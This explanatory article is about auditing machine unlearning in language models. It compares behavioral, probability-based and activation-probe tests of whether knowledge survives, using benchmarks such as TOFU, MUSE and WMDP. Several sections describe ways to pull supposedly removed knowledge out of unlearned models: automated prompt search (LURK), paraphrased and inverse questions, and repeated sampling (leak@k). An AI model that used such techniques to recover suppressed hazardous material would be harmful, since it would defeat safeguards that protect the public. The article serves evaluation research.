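# Behavioral and representational tests of whether unlearned knowledge remains in a language model

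## What an unlearning audit measures

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses selected knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. In a large language model, that knowledge might be one person's private details, the text of a novel, or laboratory methods that would help someone make a pathogen. Engineers usually do this by fine-tuning, a short round of further training after the long initial one (pretraining). The forget set is the data or facts the model should lose. The retain set is the rest of the training data, on which the model should perform as before.

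After unlearning, a model that replies "I don't know" may have lost the fact, or it may only have learned to give that reply. An audit uses measurements to try to tell which happened. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), which presents a shared software framework for unlearning methods and tests, describes evaluation as arguably as hard as unlearning itself.

### Three models, and one that is usually missing

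An audit ideally compares three models. The original model is the one before unlearning, with the forget set in its training data. The unlearned model is what comes out of the procedure, and it is the one under audit. The retain-only model is a reference that engineers train in the same way but never on the forget set. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, define the goal of unlearning by this reference: the unlearned model should behave as if nobody had ever trained it on the forget set. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, write the same idea as a formula. For any measurement $m$ and any body of text $D$,

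$$m(f_{\text{unlearned}}, D) \approx m(f_{\text{retain-only}}, D).$$

The auditor needs a third model because zero is the wrong target for the score on the forget set. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on facts about fictional authors. Before that training, the model's answers to questions about them scored 0.36 on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer that runs from 0 to 1. Afterwards they scored 0.98. The 0.36 can't reflect knowledge of the authors, because they were invented and the model had not yet been trained on them. It presumably comes from stock phrasing and words in the question. An auditor who found a score of 0.36 in an unlearned model and reported that a third of the knowledge had survived would be wrong.

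A score on the forget set can also be too low. If an unlearned model predicts the forget set much worse than a model that was never trained on it, the gap is a sign that the text was once in the training data. Lee, Huang and colleagues call this over-unlearning.

Maini and colleagues point out that two retain-only reference models can give different probabilities to the same answer even if they differ only in their random seed (the arbitrary starting point of training). They therefore compare the distribution of scores over the whole forget set instead of requiring a match on each question. To do this, they use a standard statistical test for whether two samples come from the same distribution.

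For a large commercial model, the retain-only model rarely exists. Making one means repeating the training, and Dorna and colleagues say that rising training costs prevent developers from doing this whenever a deletion request comes in. Even if computation were free, someone would have to locate the forget set in the training data to leave it out. *Deletion You Can Check* (2026) distinguishes cases by whether the evaluator can do this. When a company fine-tunes a model on its own records, the evaluator knows which records went in and can repeat the run without them, which isn't possible with an unknown pretraining corpus. A famous person or a popular novel also appears in many documents besides the obvious ones.

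A developer who has the resources to train a retain-only model can deploy that model instead of using unlearning. The reference model is therefore available mostly in small test problems that researchers designed so that they could train one.

Dorna and colleagues name three such benchmarks as the most cited and used. TOFU has 20 questions and answers about each of 200 authors that Maini and colleagues invented with the help of GPT-4. Its largest standard forget set, forget10, covers 20 of these authors, or 400 questions. MUSE uses real text from the Harry Potter books and from BBC news articles published after August 2023. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced WMDP, a set of 3,668 four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The questions are a stand-in for knowledge that would help someone build a weapon.

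The baseline available to an audit depends on how the model acquired the knowledge. TOFU and MUSE add it by fine-tuning, so they can fine-tune a second copy without it as a retain-only reference. Work on WMDP starts from off-the-shelf models that learned the hazardous material in pretraining. These models have no retain-only counterpart, so the remaining baseline is the 25% that a model would get by guessing. This baseline is cruder because a model with decent general biology and no dangerous knowledge might still beat it by ruling out implausible options.

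### Following one question through the model

One of the TOFU questions asks what genre of books Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in. The correct answer is historical fiction.

A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, receives the question as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is often thousands of entries long. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates every vector using that vector and those at earlier positions. An auditor who has the model's weights can copy these intermediate vectors, called activations, after any layer, and this is the earliest point to look for the answer.

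After the last layer, the vector at the final position determines the next token. (In general, as Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, put it, the state at position $p$ predicts token $p+1$.) The model multiplies that vector by a large matrix to get one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then rescales the scores into probabilities that add up to one. To find the probability of a whole answer, the auditor doesn't wait for the model to write it. The auditor feeds in the question $q$ followed by the correct answer $a$, reads off the probability that the model gave to each answer token in its turn, and multiplies:

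$$P(a \mid q) = \prod_{i=1}^{|a|} P(a_i \mid q, a_{<i}).$$

Here $|a|$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $a_{<i}$ is the answer tokens before the $i$-th. The product shrinks as answers get longer, so Maini and colleagues raise it to the power $1/|a|$. Others report the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum.

Written text comes last, after the software has repeatedly picked a token, appended it to the question, and run the network again until the answer is complete. Under greedy decoding, it always picks the most probable token. A generation test grades the finished text, for instance with ROUGE or another model as judge. The usual WMDP score falls between text and probability. Li and colleagues compare the logits of the letters A, B, C and D and count the highest as the model's answer, so the model cannot answer "I don't know".

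Some of the information in a model's activations never reaches its output. Greedy text keeps only the most probable token at each step, and the probabilities reflect only what the last layer's vector passes on. So a fact can leave a trace in the activations and none in the text. But a model that consistently writes the right answers must be computing them from activations that carry the information.

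Activations are numbers, so an auditor needs a tool to read an answer from them. One such tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the activations at one layer. For each possible label, such as "historical fiction" or "romance", the probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. The auditor fits the weights on examples with known labels, without changing the language model, and then checks the probe's predictions on examples not used for fitting.

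Unlearning methods also act at different points along this path. GradDiff (Gradient Difference) trains the model to predict the forget set worse and the retain set well, by minimising the prediction loss on the retain set minus the loss on the forget set. NPO (Negative Preference Optimization) treats the answers in the forget set as examples of what not to write, and its gradient for an answer shrinks once the model gives that answer much less probability than the original model did. Zhang and colleagues designed it this way because simply raising the loss soon made their models produce gibberish. RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which Li and colleagues introduced together with WMDP, pushes the model's activations away from their original values on hazardous text and keeps them close to those values on harmless text.

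GradDiff and NPO directly optimise answer probabilities, which an auditor may later measure, and RMU directly alters the activations that a probe uses. A good result on the quantity a method was built to change is weaker evidence that the knowledge was removed than a good result on another quantity.

In an example with invented numbers, an engineer has made a model unlearn facts about Carmen Montenegro. When asked for her genre, the unlearned model outputs "I don't know", but it assigns a probability of 0.004 to the right answer, historical fiction, and 0.001 to each of three wrong answers (romance, crime and science fiction). The retain-only model assigns 0.001 to each of the four answers.

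Historical fiction never appears in the greedy text, but the unlearned model makes this right answer four times as likely as the retain-only reference model does, a gap of about 1.39 in natural logarithms. Among the four candidate answers, the right one has 57% of the combined probability in the unlearned model and 25% in the retain-only model. On a single question, a factor of four might be an accident of training, but the same pattern across all 400 questions of forget10 would be very hard to explain that way. These numbers don't show what a linear probe would find in the activations.

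### What it means for knowledge to remain

"The knowledge is still there" can mean that the model was trained on a certain text, that it holds a certain fact, or that it can state the fact when asked. These three claims are easy to confuse.

The Harry Potter half of MUSE shows that whether a model was trained on a text is a separate question from whether it contains facts from that text. The forget set is the novels, and the retain set is articles about them from a fan wiki. A retain-only model has never trained on the novels but may still have learned many facts from them through the wiki. Conversely, an over-unlearned model may be unable to answer any questions about a text while its abnormal predictions reveal that the text was in its training data. A model can also state a fact without containing that knowledge, for example by guessing correctly on a four-choice question.

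Lee and colleagues give MUSE separate measures for word-for-word copying, for answers to questions, and for whether training on a text can be detected. The third measure uses membership inference, which tries to infer from a model's predictions whether a given text was in its training data. Such tests can be wrong even about membership. *Deletion You Can Check* reports a membership score of 0.257, where 0.5 is chance, for a model retrained without the records to be forgotten. The metric therefore rejected the reference model that unlearning is supposed to match. A membership score is only as good as the unseen texts used for comparison, and it doesn't measure whether the model can answer a question.

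The three audit criteria mostly concern the other two claims, that a model holds a fact and that it can state it. Each criterion uses the retain-only model as its baseline, if one exists. Knowledge remains under the generation criterion if the unlearned model writes the right answers more often than the retain-only model does. It remains under the probability criterion if the unlearned model gives the right answers more probability. It remains under the probe criterion if a linear probe predicts the right answers better from the unlearned model's activations than the same kind of probe does from the retain-only model's. Information that meets the probe criterion is called decodable.

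Researchers saw early on that a model could pass one criterion and fail another. Maini and colleagues (2024) used the phrase "illusion of forgetting" for a model that starts to answer wrongly while giving the correct answer the same probability as before. In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) used both trivia questions and linear probes to test a single model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) called current audits superficial because they typically check outputs and do not verify that the information is gone from the model's internal representations.

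That complaint rests on an assumption about what counts as recovering knowledge, which is the point in dispute. An auditor who reports that knowledge remains has to say what counts as recovering it. If the unlearned model writes out the fact more often than a retain-only model, which never learned it, there is little to dispute. It is less clear whether the auditor has recovered the knowledge if the unlearned model doesn't write the answer and gives it no more probability than the retain-only model does, but a probe fitted by the auditor can still identify the answer from the activations.

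## The case for judging by what the model writes

Someone who asks a company to delete their phone number from a chatbot mainly wants it to stop giving the number out. A deployed model can disclose a phone number, dangerous instructions or pages of a novel only through its output, so on the behavioral view, an audit should judge outputs. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) defines unlearning this way, requiring that the model's responses after the procedure not answer the questions in the forget set. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, likewise defines effectiveness by whether a model still outputs or leaks the forgotten material.

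Written answers are also easy to check. The person who filed the deletion request can see whether an answer contains their phone number, without access to the weights or any knowledge of machine learning. A linear probe has to be trained, so a critic can ask how much of its result came from that training rather than from the model.

In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) explain that "unlearning" can mean either removing the influence of training data from a model or suppressing content in its outputs. They note that researchers usually judge success by prompting, and warn that models "are not equivalent to their outputs". But their own example also supports judging a model by its outputs. A developer could delete every document containing a certain phone number, retrain from scratch, and still get a model that can produce the number, because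 it has learned what phone numbers look like. The number's owner would care about that output wherever it came from.

An auditor concerned only with disclosure can therefore require that the model never write the fact. To test whether knowledge remains, the auditor must still compare the model with a retain-only model.

### How software grades the answers

An audit can produce tens of thousands of answers, so software usually grades them. ROUGE, the word-overlap score, takes little compute but is often wrong. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model was asked about Carmen Montenegro's genre and answered that she predominantly writes in the genre of fantasy. This is false, but it scores 0.8 on ROUGE because most of its words match the reference sentence.

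*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) reports the opposite error, in which an answer had a ROUGE score of only 0.20 but still contained the key term the model was supposed to forget. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) compared graders with human judgments on 360 queries and found that ROUGE agreed poorly with people, while a language model acting as judge agreed almost perfectly. Switching between the two graders changed the ranking of unlearning methods.

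Entailment grading uses a second model, trained to decide whether one text implies another. It returns 1 if the answer implies the reference and 0 if not. It correctly gives the fantasy answer a 0. But it gives no partial credit, and an incomplete answer can still get a 1. In one example in *Leak@k*, an author's leadership books cover personal growth, professional development and organizational effectiveness, according to the reference. An answer that leaves out organizational effectiveness still gets a 1. That score is probably right for an audit, although the answer doesn't strictly entail the reference.

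A model acting as judge reads the question, the reference and the answer, then gives a verdict that depends heavily on its instructions. *Harry Potter is Still Here!* (To and Le, 2025) tested judges on 50 questions and answers about Harry Potter. With a simple prompt from earlier work, GPT-4o-mini had a precision of 0.28, so about seven in ten of the leaks it reported were not leaks. Step-by-step reasoning and worked examples raised its precision to 0.76, and a slower, more expensive model made no mistakes on the 50. Judges can also disagree with each other. In *GRACE* (2026), three judges agreed strongly on five grading dimensions but disagreed on a sixth.

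### "The model doesn't say it" depends on how hard the auditor tries

The generation test that needs the least compute is to put each question to the model once and take the greedy answer. Deployed chatbots usually sample instead, drawing each token at random according to its probability. Scholten and colleagues argue that a greedy test therefore misses leaks that ordinary users would see.

An auditor can also try harder by rewording the question. In *GONE*, Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) trained models to unlearn facts from the Wikidata database using only direct questions, then asked about each fact in several ways. After NPO, Llama-3-8B had an unlearning score (1 is best) of 0.64 on direct questions, 0.60 on paraphrases, and 0.21 on inverse questions, which give the answer and ask for the subject. Its score on inverse questions was 0.10 before any unlearning. A model that no longer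 states a fact in one direction may therefore still state it in the other. An auditor can also translate the question, since training on English questions need not change the answers in French.

*Learning What to Forget* (2026) reports the worst grade over a set of paraphrases and light prompting attacks. A low worst-case grade is stronger evidence of unlearning than a low average, but it covers only the prompts tested.

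Stronger prompting elicits more of the unlearned knowledge. To and Le built LURK, a program that automatically searches for text to append to a question and stops when a judge model detects a Harry Potter reference that wasn't in the question. In versions of Llama-2-13B that had undergone unlearning, LURK raised the share of prompts that produced such a reference from 15.5% to 53.4% with one unlearning method and from 29.1% to 79.7% with another. An earlier audit of this type, in *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning* (2024), recovered unlearned knowledge on 54% of questions.

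The LURK figures are hard to interpret as amounts of surviving knowledge. One unlearned model produced references on 79.7% of prompts with added text, more than the 69.7% that the original Llama-2-13B produced without it. To and Le did not run the search on the original model. They also did not run it on a model that had never trained on the books, although they used one for a different measure. The search steers replies towards a magical theme, and any correct reference counts, even if it doesn't answer the question. Some of the increase may therefore come from the search itself.

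A search for a prompt that produces a known answer can put that answer into the prompt. One published prompt-search procedure made Llama 2 13B reproduce a famous hockey quotation, which the procedure's developers counted as evidence of memorization. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) repeated this result, then used the same procedure to make the model produce a basketball player's remark from the 2026 NBA Finals, which took place long after the model's training data ended. A related method optimises the input vectors directly instead of choosing words. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that this method is not a reliable test of unlearning.

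### Leak@k

Repeated sampling doesn't have this problem, because the question stays the same. Reisizadeh and colleagues' measure, leak@k, takes $k$ independent samples for one question, grades each from 0 to 1, and keeps the highest grade. Leak@k is the expected value of that highest grade:

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{1 \le j \le k} S_j\right],$$

where $S_j$ is the grade of the $j$-th sample. If the grader only answers yes or no and each sample leaks with probability $p$, this equals $1-(1-p)^k$. The benchmark score is the average over questions.

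To estimate the probability that at least one of $k$ samples contains a leak, they drew $n = 200$ samples per question and calculated the share of all possible batches of $k$ that contain one. If $c$ of the $n$ samples contain a leak, that share is $1 - \binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. This estimate has the same expected value as the result from a single batch of $k$ but is less noisy.

Their main test used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and the 400 questions in TOFU's forget10. They sampled answers from the model's full, unmodified distribution and scored them with the entailment grader. The table gives some of the scores. BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO, and RULE-GradDiff is their own method.

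| Model | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 64 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.844 | 0.886 |
| Retain-only | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.565 | 0.622 |
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.786 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.692 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.496 | 0.552 |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.029 | 0.041 |

Drawing one sample instead of taking the greedy answer changes the average leak rate little, but it spreads the leaks across more questions. NPO leaked on 19.0% of questions under greedy decoding and in 20.5% of single samples. The 81% of questions with a clean greedy answer now leaked in about one sample in nine, while the others no longer leaked every time. Repeated sampling then catches the rare leaks. Reisizadeh and colleagues trace these to the first revealing token. Once that token is sampled by chance, the model assigns higher probability to the rest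 of the answer. In a question about a fee of £45.50, the "4" had a probability of 0.18 after the pound sign, the first "5" had 0.64, and later digits had 0.86. These numbers come from only two sampled answers, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't establish how common it is.

The result also depends on the sampling settings. Many systems use top-p sampling, which discards the least likely tokens and draws from the rest. With a strict cut-off of 0.2, leakage on TOFU barely rose with $k$. A company could therefore lower its leak@k by tightening the cut-off without changing the model, although anyone who had the weights could loosen it again.

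Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that existing methods give only an illusion of forgetting. That conclusion looks less general when the methods are compared with the retain-only baseline, which scores 0.622 at $k = 128$. NPO exceeds that score by 0.123 and GradDiff by 0.213, so both leak more than the baseline. But four of the seven methods tested, including BLUR-NPO, score below the baseline at every $k$. RULE-GradDiff is far enough below to look over-unlearned. RULE-GradDiff also repeatedly samples the model and adds leaking answers to the forget set, so it comes close to training directly for a low leak@k.

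### When a lucky guess would count

A retain-only model can reach 0.622 partly because some answers are guessable. One MUSE question is about which number will replace bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland. The answer is 669, and the retain-only model produced it within 64 samples. Grading errors can also raise the score, because it is the maximum over all samples and a single wrongly passed answer is enough. If the grader passes 1% of wrong answers, a model with none of the tested knowledge has a 72% chance of appearing to leak it at least once in 128 samples.

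In the invented Carmen Montenegro example, the unlearned model gives "historical fiction" a probability of 0.004 and the retain-only model gives it 0.001. If the draws are independent and no other wording counts, the unlearned model writes the answer at least once with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.004)^{64} \approx 23\%$$

in 64 draws, and about 98% in 1,000. The retain-only model does so with probability 6% and 63%. The gap between them is widest at around 460 draws, where the figures are 84% and 37%. By 5,000 draws, both are above 99%, and the test can no longer tell the models apart.

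*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) frames the risk as that of a regular user querying the model $n$ times. Solving the formula for $n$ shows that a 95% chance of seeing the answer takes 748 draws from the unlearned model and 2,995 from the retain-only one. Finding no leaks in a smaller sample is weak evidence. Scholten and colleagues give a formula for an upper bound on the leak probability, based on the number of leaks seen. With no leaks in 200 samples, it shows with 95% confidence only that the probability is below about 1.5%. The unlearned model in the example would produce no leaks in 200 samples 45% of the time.

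The choice of $k$ should reflect how many attempts a real user could make, and the auditor should report the retain-only score at the same $k$. Where no retain-only model exists, comparable text from after the training cutoff can give a rough baseline. Cooper and colleagues did this with Wikipedia passages. Under greedy decoding, the OLMo 2 32B model completed the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.5% of passages from its training data and 1.8% of passages written after the cutoff, so about a quarter of the apparent memorization was ordinary predictability. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. TOFU's key facts are often only a few tokens long, so a single match is weak evidence that the model retains the fact.

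Cooper and colleagues also set an upper limit on effort, calling text "extractable" only if a realistic budget can produce it. This is close to what the behavioral view means by recovery. They compute the probability of passages directly, without sampling, and find evidence that Llama 3.1 70B memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book would appear word for word, with 95% probability, within 100,000 queries. At the largest threshold they use as evidence of memorization in books, a passage would take about $3 \times 10^{21}$ attempts.

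### Refusals and gibberish

A model can also fail to give an answer for reasons other than ignorance, and this is the main objection to generation tests. In *GONE*, one method got a perfect 1.000 on direct questions while the model refused to answer 71.5% of the time. Its performance on facts it was supposed to keep fell from 0.73 to 0.27. On the biology questions of WMDP, the model that Reisizadeh and colleagues tested after NPO stayed at 26% for every $k$, about what guessing would give. When they asked for free text, it wrote gibberish, and the judge recorded no leakage. A grader that looks only for the right answer gives the same score to a model that has lost the fact, one that declines to state it and one that can no longer write sentences. Critics add that the fact may still be readable inside a model with clean outputs, as Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really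 Forget?*

Defenders of the behavioral view can reply that these are failures of elicitation, which better elicitation can fix. Refusals and gibberish are visible in the text, so an auditor can count them separately instead of scoring them as forgetting. In the WMDP case, for example, Reisizadeh and colleagues added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", and the model chose it more than 90% of the time, which exposed the problem without anyone looking at the activations. Questions about retained facts also help, because a model that refuses those has learned to refuse in general.

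The reply is weaker when better elicitation also fails. If a model writes gibberish however the auditor asks, the generation test can't show whether it has lost the fact or only the ability to express it. More aggressive prompting may produce the answer, but it might also produce that answer from a model that never learned the fact. A defender of the behavioral view can accept this limit, because on this view a fact has been recovered only if a realistic prompt gets the model to write it.

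## The case for judging by the probability of the answer

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token before it writes one. On the probability view, these probabilities are better evidence of what the model knows than the text it writes, because knowledge comes in degrees. If a model makes the true answer four times as likely as each false one, it favors the true answer, even if it almost always writes something else.

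Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turn this idea into a definition. For a question $q$, they collect right and plausible wrong answers, score each one, and count how often a right answer beats a wrong one:

$$K(q) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbf{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\right].$$

Here $\Omega$ is the set of all pairs of a right answer $a$ and a wrong answer $\tilde a$, and $S$ can be any score, including the answer probability. They prefer this to grading one written answer because that answer depends on the decoding method. Suppose a model starts its answer with "dark" 40% of the time, split evenly between "dark fantasy" and "dark comedy", and with "historical" 35% of the time, nearly always followed by "fiction". Greedy decoding picks "dark" and produces an answer with a probability of 20%, although "historical fiction" has a probability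 of about 33%.

Judging by probability is most useful for models that refuse to answer. In the invented Carmen Montenegro example, the unlearned model says "I don't know" by default, and the four genres together get only 0.7% of the probability. Historical fiction accounts for 57% of the genres' combined probability, compared with 25% in the retain-only model. If refusal training made all four genres a thousand times less likely, the 57% would not change. A generation test would need hundreds of samples to find the same preference, whereas an auditor with the weights needs one pass through the model per candidate answer.

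### Turning token probabilities into a score

The simplest score is the logarithm of the answer probability, $\sum_i \log P(a_i \mid q, a_{<i})$, which favours short answers. The length-normalised version divides this sum by the number of tokens:

$$\frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{i=1}^{|a|} \log P(a_i \mid q, a_{<i}).$$

Total probability and average probability per token can rank answers differently. A two-token answer with a probability of 0.1 per token has a total probability of 0.01, while a ten-token answer with 0.6 per token has a total of about 0.006. The shorter answer ranks higher by total probability even though its average is lower.

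Averaging over tokens can also hide differences in the probability of the fact the auditor cares about. TOFU's reference answers are whole sentences, and most of their words follow from the question. Suppose a sentence has 15 tokens, of which 13 are stock phrasing with a probability of 0.95 each and the last two name the genre. If the genre has a probability of 0.004 in the unlearned model and 0.001 in the retain-only model, the length-normalised probabilities of the sentence are 0.66 and 0.60, so a fourfold difference shrinks to about 10%. Lee and colleagues avoid this in their work on activation patching by scoring only the tokens that name the fact.

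Multiple-choice scoring compares the answer choices with each other. For WMDP, Li and colleagues take the letter with the highest logit, $\hat y = \arg\max_{y} z_y$. The resulting accuracy is easy to compare across models, but it discards the margin, so a correct letter counts the same whether it has 26% or 97% of the probability. For TOFU's questions about real authors and world facts, Maini and colleagues keep the margin by computing the correct answer's share of the choices' total probability, $P(a_1 \mid q)/\sum_i P(a_i \mid q)$. The 57% in the example is this share.

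For the forget set, they use a measure called the truth ratio:

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{\hat a \in \mathcal{A}} P(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}.$$

In this formula, $\tilde a$ is a paraphrase of the correct answer, and $\mathcal{A}$ is a set of five false answers that GPT-4 wrote in a similar form. The formula uses a paraphrase because fine-tuning raises the probability of the exact training sentence, which might reflect memory for the wording rather than the fact. The false answers are in the numerator, so a higher ratio means more forgetting, and a ratio of 1 means no preference between the correct answer and the false ones.

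If each genre in the example counts as a single token, the truth ratio is 0.25 for the unlearned model and 1 for the retain-only model. In 15-token sentences that differ only in the genre, the unlearned model's ratio rises to 0.91. A model can therefore have a truth ratio close to 1 and still give the right answer a much higher probability than the wrong ones, so the ratio means little unless it is compared with the retain-only model's.

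### Forget quality

Maini and colleagues compute the truth ratio for every question in the forget set, once with the unlearned model and once with the retain-only model. They then compare the two sets of values with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. Let $F_U(x)$ be the share of questions on which the unlearned model's ratio is at most $x$, and $F_R(x)$ the same share for the retain-only model. The test statistic is the largest gap between them:

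$$D = \sup_x |F_U(x) - F_R(x)|.$$

Forget quality is the p-value of this test, the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets came from one distribution. A high p-value counts as good forgetting. The test passed some basic checks with Llama-2-7B. Comparing retain-only models trained on different shares of the data gave p-values of at least 0.77 on forget-set questions. Comparing the original model with a retain-only model on the 400 questions of forget10 gave a p-value of $2.4 \times 10^{-19}$.

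The p-value depends on the size of the forget set as well as on how much the model has forgotten. With $n$ questions for each model, the formula that Maini and colleagues give reduces to

$$p = 2e^{-nD^2}.$$

*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) lists a p-value of 0.0030 for an original model on TOFU's smallest forget set, which has 40 questions. Solving for $D$ gives a gap of about 0.40 there and about 0.33 for the original model on forget10, even though the p-value on forget10 is far lower. In the same results, a method that trains the model to say it doesn't know has a p-value of 0.097 on the 40 questions, above the usual 0.05 threshold. That corresponds to a gap of about 0.27, which would give a p-value of around $10^{-13}$ with 400 questions. An auditor should report $D$ along with $p$, and shouldn't read a high p-value from 40 questions as proof that two models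 match.

The test also pools all the questions, so a model could keep some facts and over-unlearn others and still have roughly the right overall distribution. Maini and colleagues also warn that a model that writes gibberish may give right and wrong answers equally low probabilities, which can produce the same truth ratios as a retain-only model. They therefore report forget quality together with performance on other material. Multiple-choice accuracy needs the same precaution. In *Cascade* (2026), a model unlearned with one of the methods tested scored 23.45% on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, about what guessing would give, but it scored only 26.89% on the general exam benchmark MMLU, so it had lost much more than its knowledge of cybersecurity.

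### Bounds from sampled answers

Scholten and colleagues also treat the output distribution as the thing to test, but they study it through samples. They draw $n$ answers to a fixed prompt, grade the leakage in each from 0 to 1, and compute upper bounds that hold with a chosen confidence whatever the shape of the distribution. If $X$ is the leakage in the next answer and $F_n(x)$ is the share of samples with leakage of at most $x$, then with confidence $1-\alpha$,

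$$\Pr(X > x) \le 1 - F_n(x) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}.$$

They give similar bounds for the average leakage and its standard deviation. The guarantees are loose. With 1,024 samples and 95% confidence, the square root is 0.038, so even if none of the samples leaks, the bound still allows a 3.8% chance of a leak in each answer. Their bound for yes-or-no grading is tighter, at about 0.3% in the same case.

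They applied the yes-or-no bound to a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Greedy answers suggested that nothing was left, but for 38% of the questions the bound on the leak probability was above 10%. This result is weaker than it sounds, because an upper bound isn't a measured leak rate, any answer with the right keyword counted as a leak, and there was no baseline from a model that had never read the books. Their TOFU tests are more direct evidence for looking at the whole distribution. For one question, they drew 1,024 answers from each of several unlearned models, and pairs of models with identical greedy scores had clearly different distributions. With two of the methods, the average over samples matched the greedy score but the samples varied considerably, so the average alone would have hidden the worst answers.

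Scholten and colleagues also propose adding a training term that makes the model's answers to forget-set questions less varied. This reduces leaks in samples, but it may still leave the true answer more likely than the alternatives. If the invented model became more certain of its refusal and all four genres became ten times less likely, historical fiction would appear in samples about a tenth as often, but its share of the four genres' total probability would still be 57%.

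### Why too little probability also counts

An unlearning method can also fail by making the right answer less likely than it is in the retain-only model, which is called over-unlearning. Suppose a method pushes historical fiction down to 0.00001 and leaves the three wrong genres at 0.001, so that the truth ratio is 100. A test that rewards low probabilities for the right answer would rate this model above the retain-only model, but anyone who can see the probabilities can identify the right answer as the least likely of the four genres. To suppress only that genre, the model has to distinguish it from the others, so its weights still carry information about the answer, even if the unlearning itself put it there.

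If the probability of each of the four genres fell to 0.00001, an auditor could not tell from the probabilities which genre was right. But such unusually low values would still suggest that someone had targeted the question. An auditor should therefore check both the right answer's probability and its share of the total across all the options.

Published evaluations often penalize a model for forgetting too little but not for forgetting too much. In *Cascade*, the retrained reference models give the forget-set answers probabilities of 0.124 and 0.108, yet the results treat lower values as better without limit. In *Forget What Comes Next* (2026), a retrained model correctly answers two TOFU questions, about an author's gender and birthplace, without having seen them, presumably because the name or the question reveals the answer. To compare its own method's answers fairly, the paper uses the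 unlearning strength whose ROUGE score (0.417) is closest to the retrained model's (0.408). Stronger unlearning would have lowered the score further, so this choice guards against forgetting too much as well as too little.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is two-sided too, since $D$ uses the absolute gap. So is PrivLeak, a measure in the MUSE benchmark:

$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{retain-only}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retain-only}}} \times 100.$$

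The AUC measures how well a membership test, based on the least likely tokens in each text, separates the forget set from text that was never in training. Under-unlearning and over-unlearning move PrivLeak away from zero in opposite directions. *GROM* (2026) reports a PrivLeak of −0.22 for its method on MUSE, very close to the target of zero. *EvoMU* (2026) cautions that the membership test's results can vary a lot between random samples of the data, so a value this close to zero may be partly luck.

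A more demanding version tests each example separately. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) describes training some models that unlearn an example and others that never see it, then comparing how likely the audited model's output is under each group. This detects any consistent difference between the groups, in either direction, but it takes many training runs.

There is good evidence that unlearning changes a model's responses in detectable ways. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025) collected responses from four models before and after unlearning on WMDP, and trained a classifier to tell from the text alone which version had produced each one. For models unlearned with RMU, the classifier was right for 91% to 95% of responses to new WMDP questions. On general exam questions, its accuracy ranged from 54%, close to chance, for the 7-billion-parameter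 Zephyr to 96% for the 34-billion-parameter Yi. For models unlearned with NPO, it was right at least 98.8% of the time for every model and every type of prompt, including ordinary chat.

Chen and colleagues compared unlearned models with the original models. A retain-only model would also differ from the original on questions about the forget set, because it wouldn't know the answers, so high accuracy at telling the models apart on those questions doesn't prove over-unlearning. But missing knowledge about weapons shouldn't change answers to unrelated prompts, so it doesn't explain the NPO results on those prompts. After RMU, Zephyr's responses look altered on hazardous topics and normal elsewhere, so an outsider could infer roughly what the developer had tried to remove.

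### Wording, elimination and hidden probabilities

One objection to probability scores is that they depend on wording. The probability of "historical fiction" leaves out "novels set in the past", and rewording the question may change all the scores. Gekhman and colleagues' full definition covers every phrasing of the question and the answer, but their experiments used one phrasing per question to save computation. Li and colleagues tested all models with the same standard prompt format, which makes the scores comparable but does not show that they would hold in another format. Comparing right and wrong answers in matching sentences cancels some of the effect of wording. In Lee and colleagues' activation-patching work, the truth ratio separated models trained on the forget set from the rest better than plain probability did. Sampled answers have an advantage here because a good grader can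 recognise a leak in any wording.

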